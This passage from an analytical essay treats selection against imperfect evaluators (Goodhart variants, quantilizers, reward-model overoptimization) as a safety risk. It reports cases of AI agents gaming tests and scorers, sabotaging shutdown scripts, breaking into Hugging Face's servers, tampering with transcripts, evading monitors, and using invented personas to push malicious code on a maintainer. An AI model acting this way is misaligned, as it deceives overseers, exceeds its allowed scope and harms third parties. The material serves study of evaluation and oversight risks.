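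One participant compared two hardware flaws, Rowhammer and Meltdown. Rowhammer lets a program change data in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing the data next to it. The participant said few people worried about it because the demonstrations were slow and unreliable. Meltdown lets a program read data it shouldn't be able to reach, and it came with a demonstration that took passwords from a password manager. The participant believed the chip maker Intel took Meltdown seriously only because of demonstrations like this.

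Another participant replied that the rule applies only to some claims. It is reasonable to ask for a demonstration when someone says a program has a particular flaw, but if a developer says a program almost certainly has no serious flaws, a critic can doubt it without naming one, because so many similar claims have turned out to be false. Somebody else answered that software has a long history of such failures and advanced AI does not. The same disagreement came up over Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, whose developers presume that attackers could exploit certain crashes even when nobody has shown how. One side saw this as proof that security people don't always wait for demonstrations. The other said Mozilla can presume it partly because the security community has already built tens of thousands of serious attacks from very similar flaws.

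Recorded incidents now partly meet the demand for demonstrations, but demonstrations can also mislead. Graham and colleagues describe a study in which AI models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished their work. This looked like self-preservation. When other researchers clarified in the instructions that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, most of the resistance disappeared.

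Waiting for a full-scale demonstration isn't always sensible either. One participant pointed out that in 2006 cryptographers held a conference on defending against quantum computers, when the best demonstrated attack was factoring 15 into 3 × 5. They could prepare that early because they had a mathematical account of what a larger quantum computer could do. Nobody has an equally precise account of what a more capable AI would do, so AI researchers have to rely more on experiments with weaker systems.

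## When search turns a rare error into a likely one

Critics of worst-case thinking want to know how likely a failure is before anyone works to prevent it. When a company asks its planner for several plans and carries out the one the reviewer scores highest, that likelihood can be partly calculated from the number of plans and how the reviewer's errors are distributed.

### A noisy reviewer and one with a blind spot

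Suppose the reviewer's score is a plan's true value plus an error. The value and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner writes n plans independently, and the company keeps the one with the highest score.

On average, half of the winning score is error. Value and error follow the same curve, so they contribute equally to a high score. With 100 plans, the winner scores about 3.5 but is worth about 1.8. With 10,000, it scores about 5.4 but is worth about 2.7. As the number of plans rises, the company overestimates its winner by more, but it also gets a better plan.

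Now suppose another reviewer scores every plan correctly except for one in 10,000. These exceptions would destroy the customer database, but the reviewer gives them the highest possible score. The company carries out a disastrous plan whenever the n candidates include at least one, which has probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n.

| Plans compared (n) | Noisy reviewer: average true value of the winner | Reviewer with a blind spot: chance of choosing a disaster |
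|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | over 99.9% |

The reviewer with the blind spot would score better on an ordinary test. It judges 9,999 plans in 10,000 exactly right, so a short test would almost certainly not include a plan it gets wrong.

A real reviewer may well have both faults. If the noisy reviewer also had the blind spot, and each disaster counted as −100, the average value of the chosen plan would rise to about 1.1 with 30 candidates, then fall to 0.8 with 100 and −7.4 with 1,000. With the same reviewer, more search would help at first and then do great harm.

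### The optimizer's curse

The noisy reviewer's overestimates are an example of an effect that *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes in business decisions. Analysts who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if their estimates are right on average. In the paper's simplest example, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has a standard normal error. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so on average the analyst expects 0.85 more than she gets.

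The disappointment is smaller when the options really do differ in value. (A simulation error had affected some of the published figures, but Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern in a correction.)

Their Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst already knew about options of that kind. For the noisy reviewer, this means halving every score. Halving corrects the company's expectations but doesn't change its choice, because the plans stay in the same order.

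Adjusting the scores can change which plan is best when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one plan scores 3 with the noisy reviewer and another scores 2.5 in a more careful review, whose errors have a quarter of the variance. The adjusted values are 1.5 and 2.0, so the company should choose the plan with the lower raw score.

Analysts can make this adjustment only if they know what the errors are like. A company that assumed normal errors would halve a plan's perfect score and carry out the plan anyway, while a company that knew about the blind spot would reject the plan because its score was perfect.

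### Why the shape of the errors matters

Suppose the winning plan scores 10. If value and error are both standard normal, the most likely explanation is that each is 5. An average plan with an error of 10 is about 70 billion times less likely, because a normal curve falls by a larger factor with each step away from its centre.

Other errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a normal curve, though still rare. For example, an error of 10 might be only 16 times rarer than an error of 5. A score of 10 would then be about 17,000 times more likely to come from an average plan with an error of 10 than from a plan worth 5 with an error of 5. A very high score would therefore be strong evidence of a large error and almost no evidence that the plan is good.

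*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors lead to opposite results when errors are independent of value. In the proof, only options that score above a threshold are accepted, and the threshold is then raised. If the errors have light enough tails and value has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted options grows without limit. If the errors have much heavier tails than the values do, the average falls back to that of an option picked at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the errors determines whether too much optimization is useless or harmful.

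*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n selection when there is a limit to how good an option can be. If the errors are normally distributed, the winner's value approaches that limit as n grows. If the tails of the error distribution shrink at a constant rate, the winner's value levels off somewhere between the average and the limit. If the tails are heavy, it eventually returns to the average.

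They also show that normally distributed errors can be dangerous if the evaluator is less reliable about bad options. Suppose half of all plans are worth 1, and the reviewer's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. The other half are worth −1, and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. To score 10, a good plan needs an error of 9 standard deviations, but a bad plan needs less than 4. Nearly all the plans with very high scores are therefore bad, and with enough candidates the company would do better to choose at random.

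Limiting the range of the scores wouldn't help here. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it picks the same plan even if the company rescales them all to fit between 0 and 10.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

Researchers often discuss these failures under the name of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. In its popular form, the law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this can happen:

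- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for noise. The noisy reviewer is an example.
- **Extremal:** selection reaches unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. A reviewer might learn from ordinary plans that more detail is better, and then give the highest score to a plan too long for anyone to follow.
- **Causal:** whoever is using the measure acts on it in a way that breaks its connection to the goal. Well-informed planners may write longer plans, but a company that demands longer plans will get padding.
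- **Adversarial:** an agent with different goals breaks the connection. A planner that wanted control of the network might study the reviewer and write plans to deceive it.

Only the adversarial version involves an opponent. The blind spot is an extremal failure, and a company can reach the 63% in the table just by comparing 10,000 plans. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that selection matters more than hostility, although the risk is much lower for a company comparing ten plans.

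*Embedded Agency* (2019), a theory paper about agents that are part of the world they act in, describes the regressional version as the easiest to deal with, because Bayesian adjustment works against it. The extremal version is harder to anticipate because the optimizer's behaviour can change sharply as the search gets stronger, often with little or no warning.

### A limit on the harm from selection

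We can put an upper limit on how much selection multiplies a risk, without knowing anything about the errors. Let P(x) be the probability that the planner produces plan x when it writes a single plan. Let Q(x) be the probability that the company carries out x after selection. Suppose that selection makes no plan more than M times likelier than before, so that Q(x) ≤ M × P(x) for every x. Adding up this inequality over all the disastrous plans gives:

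Q(disaster) ≤ M × P(disaster)

The same argument works for average harm. Multiplying both sides by the harm each plan would do, then adding up over all plans, shows that average harm after selection is at most M times the average harm before it.

For best-of-n, M is n. A plan can win only if it is among the n candidates, and the chance that it appears at least once is at most n × P(x). With a base rate of 0.01% and 100 candidates, this limit is 1%, almost exactly the true figure. With 10,000 candidates, the limit is 100%, which is uninformative. Gui and colleagues prove a version of this result and conclude that a defect affecting only the top 1/10,000 of scores barely matters until n is close to 10,000.

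Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design with a built-in limit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market and which gives no weight to whether it accidentally causes a crash. Taylor's "quantilizer" chooses at random from the top-scoring fraction q of options, in proportion to how likely each was before selection, rather than always choosing the one with the highest score. Every option in that group becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so M is 1/q.

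A quantilizer with q = 1/100 and a best-of-100 procedure both have M = 100. With the blind spot, each chooses a disaster about 1% of the time, so the quantilizer is no safer there. With the noisy reviewer, the quantilizer's choice is worth slightly more on average, about 1.9 compared with 1.8. No process with the same M can achieve a higher average score, because a quantilizer gives the highest-scoring options all the extra probability that the limit allows. Keeping M small makes both methods safer, but it means giving up some of the best plans along with the worst.

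This limit connects the average-case and worst-case assumptions. When M is 1, there is no selection and the company can use the measured failure rate, as it would for a pump. When M has no limit, the optimizer can choose a disaster every time even if disasters are very rare, so the company has to assume the worst. Turner's objection to AIs that maximize a grader's verdict is strongest at this extreme. Most real procedures fall in between, and the company can decide how much selection to allow. If it will accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster and the base rate is 1 in 10,000, it can compare up to ten plans.

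That calculation is for one job. If the company compares ten plans for each of 1,000 jobs, it considers 10,000 plans in total, and its chance of carrying out at least one disaster is again 63%. A company that intends to use an AI system for many jobs therefore needs a lower M or a lower base rate.

M is also the reason rarity doesn't protect Coral's one-kilobyte program. A bad input is about 10^2,300 times more likely when someone reads the code and constructs one than when inputs are tested at random.

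An error's rarity can matter more than its size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a mathematical model of five possible outputs and two evaluators, each of which overrates an output by at most 0.9. One evaluator overrates outputs that are poor but rare. Optimizing against it first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as the optimization gets stronger. The other evaluator makes its largest error on an output that is already common, so a restricted search with a budget of only two lowers the true reward to about 0.04.

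### When the limit stops helping

A company can use the limit only if it knows the base rate. If testers examine 10,000 typical plans and find no disasters, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 plans in 10,000 are disastrous. With 100 candidates, the risk could still be as high as 3%. To keep the risk below 1 in 1,000 when comparing 1,000 candidates, they would need a base rate below one in a million, and to establish that with the same confidence they would have to examine about three million plans without finding a disaster. They would also need to be able to recognise a disaster, and testers with the same blind spot as the reviewer would find none however many plans they examined.

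The base distribution may also come from an earlier search. Suppose training has rewarded empty backups until they appear in one plan out of ten, instead of one in 10,000. If the reviewer still gives these plans the top score, a company that compares ten plans will choose one with an empty backup about 65% of the time. Training has multiplied the risk by 1,000, and selection has multiplied it again by about 6.5.

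The company could measure the rate again after training and apply the limit to the new figure, but it would have to repeat this after every round of training, and the result would be misleading if the planner behaved differently during tests. A planner that privately writes a hundred drafts before submitting one raises a similar problem, because a search has already selected even its typical plans.

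Measurements of the evaluator can go out of date too. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that agreement with a trusted evaluator on fixed examples doesn't show how disagreements affect training as the model's outputs change.

Developers often try to control training by penalizing Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the original. It is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over the trained model's outputs. But limiting this average doesn't limit M. Suppose a model originally produces a harmful output once in a million uses, and training raises this to once in 100 but changes nothing else. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than half the 0.19 that comes from choosing the better of two outputs. Yet M is 10,000 for the trained model and 2 for the choice between two outputs.

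Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors make this gap as large as it could be. A model can then achieve any average reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Such a model occasionally produces an output with an enormously inflated score and otherwise behaves almost exactly as before, so its true value hardly improves. They don't show that training would find such a model, and they think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow. But they conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why training with imperfect rewards has worked so far.

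### Experiments on reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the experiment that most later work builds on, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They had it compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models to predict which answer in each pair it would score higher. Then they optimized the answers of GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, both by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

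With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, it followed the formula

gold reward = d × (α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold reward peaks when d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then made an accurate prediction for values up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both reduced the damage.

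If the reward models had been wrong only in the way the noisy reviewer is, the gold reward would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues mainly blamed extremal failures for the fall, and regressional failures for the part of the gain lost to noise. They didn't think their models were capable enough to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and they warned that the pattern might not hold for models that were. They also noted that the gold reward can't reveal mistakes that human judges would make. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

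Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. One model's scores for 16,000 passages from a chat model were roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random text were harder to interpret. They also used an automated search to find text with inflated scores. The best example was so improbable that a model using it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.03 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13. This suggests that the errors had light tails, but a sample of 16,000 would probably miss a flaw that appears once in 100,000 passages. Kwa and colleagues also expect that errors in practice aren't independent of value.

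More recent results are less dramatic than Gao's curves might suggest. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, and as many as 8,192 candidates. The highest achievable gold reward grew very slowly with the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, roughly as the square root of that number's logarithm. (For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.) In their theory, the possible gain depends on the amount of search or the information in the comparisons, whichever is smaller, so past a certain point more search can't help without more data.

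Gui and colleagues looked for cases where selection does harm by testing 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task, using existing collections of 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving writing code, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. One reward model's choices were most accurate with two candidates and 5.9 percentage points less accurate with 32. Three others reduced accuracy with any amount of selection, and choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers was between 7.6 and 17.1 points less accurate than choosing at random.

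Gui and colleagues used half the data to choose a limit on n and tested it on the other half. Across the six combinations, the limit improved accuracy by about 9 points compared with always using 32 candidates. But the researchers' new measure of the top scores predicted where a limit would help only slightly better than the reward models' ordinary accuracy at ranking answers did. So in these tests, the evaluators that failed under selection usually looked weak beforehand, unlike the reviewer with the blind spot.

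These experiments couldn't have found a blind spot that rare. If one answer in 10,000 had a fatal flaw and the top score, such answers would spoil only 0.3% of selections from 32 candidates. Gui and colleagues also tested 256 candidates on mathematics problems and found no clear decline when the reward models were given both the question and the answer. Flaws that rare would have spoiled about 2.5% of those selections, close to the uncertainty in their measurements. They say that a sample can't show that selection will stay safe with more candidates than the sample contains.

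A reward model's own scores don't reveal the problem either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models, each choosing from up to 405 candidate answers. The standard model gave its choices higher scores than the other two gave theirs, but the gold model scored the standard model's choices lowest.

Training can also exploit an evaluator in ways that selection doesn't. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared best-of-256 with reinforcement learning, using models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the improvement in the reward model's score was not matched by improvement in the gold reward. The gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty, so the penalty may work in practice even though it doesn't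 limit M. In one pairing of model and evaluator, formatting accounted for about a third of the unearned reward after training, but none of it when they selected from the original model's answers.

The models learned different behaviours depending on which reward model evaluated them. One reward model gave higher scores to confident details, and models trained against it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and companies 97% to 100% of the time, though they had already done so 83% to 95% of the time before training. Another gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and models trained against it often explained how to look something up instead of answering. One of these models left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 21%.

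## How hard current systems search against their overseers

In the experiments on reward models, a training method or a selection procedure did the searching. A capable model might also look for its evaluator's flaws by itself, after its developers have finished training it. To find out how hard current models do this, researchers can look at five things:

- how often a system exploits its evaluator, out of all the runs in which it had the chance
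- how much effort it puts in, including what it gives up
- whether it tries another route when something blocks it
- whether it hides what it did, and from whom
- whether it seeks a score or opposes its overseers

The difference between seeking a score and opposing overseers is the hardest to observe. Suppose the planner from the earlier example fakes a backup. If its only goal is the reviewer's approval, it has no reason to hide the fake from staff who don't influence the score, and it will stop once the reviewer approves the plan. If its goal is control of the network, it will hide the fake from anyone who might correct it, and it may behave perfectly for months while it waits for a better opportunity. The two planners can look the same in a single run because both deceive the reviewer. But if the reviewer had no flaws, only the planner seeking control would still have a reason to cheat.

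### Cheating on tests

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often OpenAI's o3 model cheated on two sets of tasks. METR is a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. It caught o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%, and o3 cheated in every run of one task. In one case, when asked to write a very fast program, o3 submitted code that looked up the answer the scorer had already calculated.

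METR suspects the rates differ partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, much as Coral's attacker can read the code of the program he attacks. The research tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software.

The model at least sometimes understood what people wanted. After the model planned one of these cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. METR also added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said that the work would help scientists with real research, although METR thinks the scenario probably looked artificial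 to the model. People who attempt METR's tasks are paid more for better scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. These people did have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

METR wasn't training o3 in these tests, so o3 gained nothing from a high score. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat during training, where high scores were rewarded, and carried the habit into similar-looking tasks. If so, training had already done some of the searching for ways to cheat, and it produced a model inclined to search for more.

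True cheating rates are probably higher than the measured ones. METR compared two ways of detecting cheating on a set of runs by an Anthropic model. An AI monitor found four cases and a check of suspiciously high scores found three, but only two cases were on both lists. If the methods miss cases independently, the standard estimate of the total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, one more than the five METR knew about. If both methods tend to miss the same subtle cheats, there could be many more.

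*ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks that models can pass only by cheating, so cheating can be measured by counting passes. Frontier models passed frequently, and stronger models generally did so more often than weaker ones. Because the tasks have no honest solution, the results don't show how often the same models would cheat on tasks they could solve.

Stronger models don't always cheat more. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested five models on tasks adapted from METR and other sources, and found that o3 cheated by far the most, often after being told not to. But Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same company. The results also depended a good deal on the wording of the prompts.

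More recent models cheat at rates between o3's two. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five models hacking challenges that had clear rules and an intended solution. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models cheated in between 7.8% of runs, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and 14.1% (67 of 475 runs), for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The later GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6%. At that rate, if a company ran Sol ten times on such a task to pick the highest-scoring result, there would be about a 74% chance that at least one run included an attempt to cheat.

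### What cheating does to a measurement

Frequent cheating can make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

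| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a reliable measurement. From other test results and the general trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. An evaluator who missed the cheating would have estimated Sol's horizon at about 24 times the figure from METR's usual method. Overestimating the horizon errs on the side of caution when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, but not when deciding whether to trust it with a month's work.

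In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had earlier examined the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use for their own work. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks, deceived their operators, or both. One agent designed an exploit that would erase itself after running. METR also found cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks.

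That 16% is a share of successes, which can rise even if a model is no more inclined to cheat. Suppose the planner cheats in 2% of runs and those runs always pass as successes. Cheats then make up about 2% of its successes on easy jobs, where 90% of honest runs succeed, and about 17% on hard jobs, where only 10% do. So an overseer who looks only at impressive results on hard problems will encounter cheating far more often than the planner's overall record would suggest.

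### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, work on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

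The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. For the test, OpenAI had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, filters meant to block hacking. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though it didn't investigate this.

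The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be broken using the specified weakness. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had one of these impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some of them found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without breaking into anything, and they could have passed by submitting them. But agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had used the intended weakness. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for a way past this scorer, although OpenAI had set up no such check.

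The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents sought records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show how the scorer worked. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other runs. The main motive was labeled as understanding the scorer for about 60 and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't check these labels in detail, and says that the motives often overlapped.

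Nobody had asked for any of this, and the instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness. In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of scope. One agent acknowledged this but continued anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before it began. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, because the results might help others. One agent with a large remaining budget wrote that sacrificing its own chance was rational because the information had high value to many, though METR couldn't confirm that it followed through. This doesn't fit a simple picture of agents that each seek their own score. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate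 in certain cases, which could explain the behavior.

The agents also adapted. When Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots, they looked for workarounds, and when one agent found a way into Hugging Face's servers, hundreds dropped other projects to join in. They were worse at working out why things happened. After some of their virtual machines restarted unexpectedly, they claimed to have found patterns on very little evidence and had to retract the claims. In the period that METR studied, they never found a general way to fool the scorer. Even so, they spent days on organised work towards one aim, which doesn't much resemble the behaviour of the distracted power-plant operator that Hägele and colleagues imagined.

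### Hiding from the scorer

Evidence of concealment helps distinguish agents that seek a score from agents that oppose their overseers. At least 20% of the agents in METR's transcripts expressed a clear interest in tampering with those transcripts, or about 50% by a looser count. In at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7%, agents made the record misrepresent what they had done. All the cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, though it might have missed more skilful tampering. Agents also tried to delete earlier entries, but as far as METR could tell, none succeeded.

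In every case of tampering METR saw, the agent's reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer. Agents also frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, usually because a check blocked their next step. METR found only rare, weak signs that agents intended to deceive people. The clearest was that some agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious code they submitted to Hugging Face. The agents also didn't try to disguise their written reasoning, in which anyone investigating could read their plans.

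That is roughly how a score-seeker would behave, but it gave the overseers little protection. METR searched the transcripts for agents that considered warning a person about the attack and found between three and six, none of which did. Some thought reporting the problem wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few agents showed restraint. One refused to take part in the attack. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it.

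Pope said that ChatGPT doesn't look for prompts that would make it misbehave. These results don't contradict him, because the agents searched for flaws in their evaluator, not in themselves. But his remark gives whoever is responsible for the evaluator little reassurance.

METR's account is limited as evidence about the agents' motives. The transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that Sol had lied. OpenAI also chose the dates that METR examined. These ended on July 13, and agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

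### Fake identities in a British test

A few weeks later, AISI discovered that agents it was testing had acted against real people. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. OpenAI adds that the prompt specified which networks the agents could attack and named several they couldn't, but didn't specify what they could use the internet for.

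In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

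This deception was aimed at people, unlike most of the concealment in the Hugging Face attack. AISI still attributes it to the task. The agent had a difficult goal and kept looking for ways to reach it, some of which depended on a person who could refuse. So deceiving people isn't enough to show that a system opposes its overseers. No agent tried to break out of AISI's secure test environment or attack AISI's own systems, though an opponent with this much skill might be expected to.

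The misconfigured prompts don't fully explain this behaviour, because some agents did the same even when they had the information needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI can't say with certainty when the agents understood that their targets were real, and the evidence it has analysed so far is mixed.

Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs. AISI used it in 43 runs, so its rate is about 21%. Sol's rate is one in 35, or about 3%, and the other five models had no such cases in 44 runs. But the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and reused, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. The 21% is therefore a poor guide to how often a fresh copy of Mythos 5 would start something like this.

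AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's successor to Sol, in a simulation. The software security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks on simulated maintainers of open-source projects. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

In other tests, Astra looks safer than Sol. Socket also describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a credential and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and possibly destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tests.

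Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials. An overseer would therefore learn little about a particular job from one overall rate of misconduct.

### The chimpanzee problem

A year before these incidents, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI warned in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) against reading too much into this kind of evidence. They compare studies of AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers raised her like a child and wanted the project to succeed. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been cueing the answers without realising it. One of Nim's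 "sentences", 16 signs long, was a repeated demand for an orange. The apes may have made signs more or less at random until food arrived, which explained the evidence as well as language did.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. They say it relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes models in terms of intentions without ruling out simpler explanations. Many of the tests also push the model towards misconduct. In one, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then gave it information suggesting that its developers wanted something else. In another, models sometimes cheated at chess by altering the board, especially after being told that they couldn't win by normal play. Such tests may show that a model can misbehave without showing that it is inclined to. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk of scheming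 seriously, but argue that the methods couldn't support strong claims either way.

The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence that models can attack things without researchers telling them to win at any cost. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no such instruction, and they had rules against what they did. The evidence is also more than anecdotal, because AISI reviewed all 122 of its runs and METR searched its transcripts for cases that would count against its first impressions, such as agents that refused. This is partly what Terrace did when he went back to a full record, although METR used an AI model to read its transcripts, which introduces a bias that Terrace's videotapes didn't have.

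The lack of control conditions is still a problem. In both incidents, the task was hacking, developers or testers had turned safeguards off, and some of the agents had goals they couldn't reach honestly. Learning which of these mattered would require running the same models on solvable tasks with the classifiers on, and on tasks unrelated to hacking. Similarly, Astra appeared able to hide its reasoning from OpenAI's monitors in the company's own tests, but OpenAI notes that this was largely because it had instructed the model to try.

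A more mundane explanation has not been ruled out either. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggested that the system may just be trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information and influencing the evaluator become useful in doing so. Summerfield and colleagues themselves liken Nim's begging to reward hacking. If the system was only trying to complete its task, the incidents are weak evidence of scheming, but they are still good evidence for the argument Yudkowsky gives to Coral, which does not require the system to be hostile.

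Some details are harder to explain as attempts to raise a score. While METR was evaluating Sol, OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. This looks more like hiding from overseers if the concealment would not have improved a score, but METR doesn't describe the circumstances, so we can't tell. METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* concludes that the agents it studied inside AI companies early in the year plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

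### How often in ordinary use?

Critics also want to know the base rate, the share of ordinary jobs in which a model does something like this, but the incidents don't show it. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and that the configurations it tested aren't commercially available. The closest substitute is the simulation of 54,218 tasks, which found about one serious flag for Astra in every 1,600 tasks. At that rate, most individual users would never encounter one, but a company that gave Astra a million similar tasks would expect about 630 serious flags. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each one could do and whether anyone would notice.

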